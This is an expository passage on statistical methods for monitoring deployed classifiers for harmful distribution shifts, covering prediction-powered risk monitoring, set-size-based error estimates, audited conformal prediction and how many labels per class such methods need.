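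Unlabelled data can help a monitor with few true labels detect a harmful shift sooner. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a second model to estimate the error rate on unlabelled inputs, then correct the estimate with a few true labels. In their main image test, noise gradually increased, and the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The error rate passed the permitted level at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, a monitor using only the labelled images did so at about step 800, and a monitor without labels never did. Having labels therefore mattered more in this test than adding unlabelled images, which shortened the delay by about a fifth.

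Set size could replace the second model in this method. Suppose that on source data the top label was wrong for 5% of one-label sets and 40% of two-label sets. If a new batch has 60% one-label and 40% two-label sets, the predicted error rate is 19%. If the same calculation predicts 18% for the labelled sample, but the top label is actually wrong for 27% of it, the operator adds the 9-point difference to the 19% and gets 28%. This correction removes the bias even if the source error rates no longer hold.

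The gain in precision depends on how strongly set size still correlates with whether a prediction is right. With a correlation of 0.4, the best weighting and plenty of unlabelled data, 196 labels give the same precision as about 233 labels used alone. If there is no correlation, the weight on set size can be reduced to zero, so no precision is lost.

Labels can also improve the sets. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) use part of a small labelled target sample to train a second model that predicts where the classifier is wrong. If a two-class classifier predicts "repay" and the second model gives that prediction a 60% chance of being right, the new probabilities are 0.6 for "repay" and 0.4 for the other class. They use the rest of the sample to set a new threshold. In their experiments, this improved coverage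 on the inputs where the classifier was least reliable and kept the sets informative.

Building reliable sets for every class takes many more labels than estimating overall accuracy. In the procedure from Han and colleagues, with ten classes, a 90% coverage target and 95% confidence, each class needs at least 57 labelled examples to have a finite threshold, or at least 570 in total. Examples of rare classes take the longest to collect.
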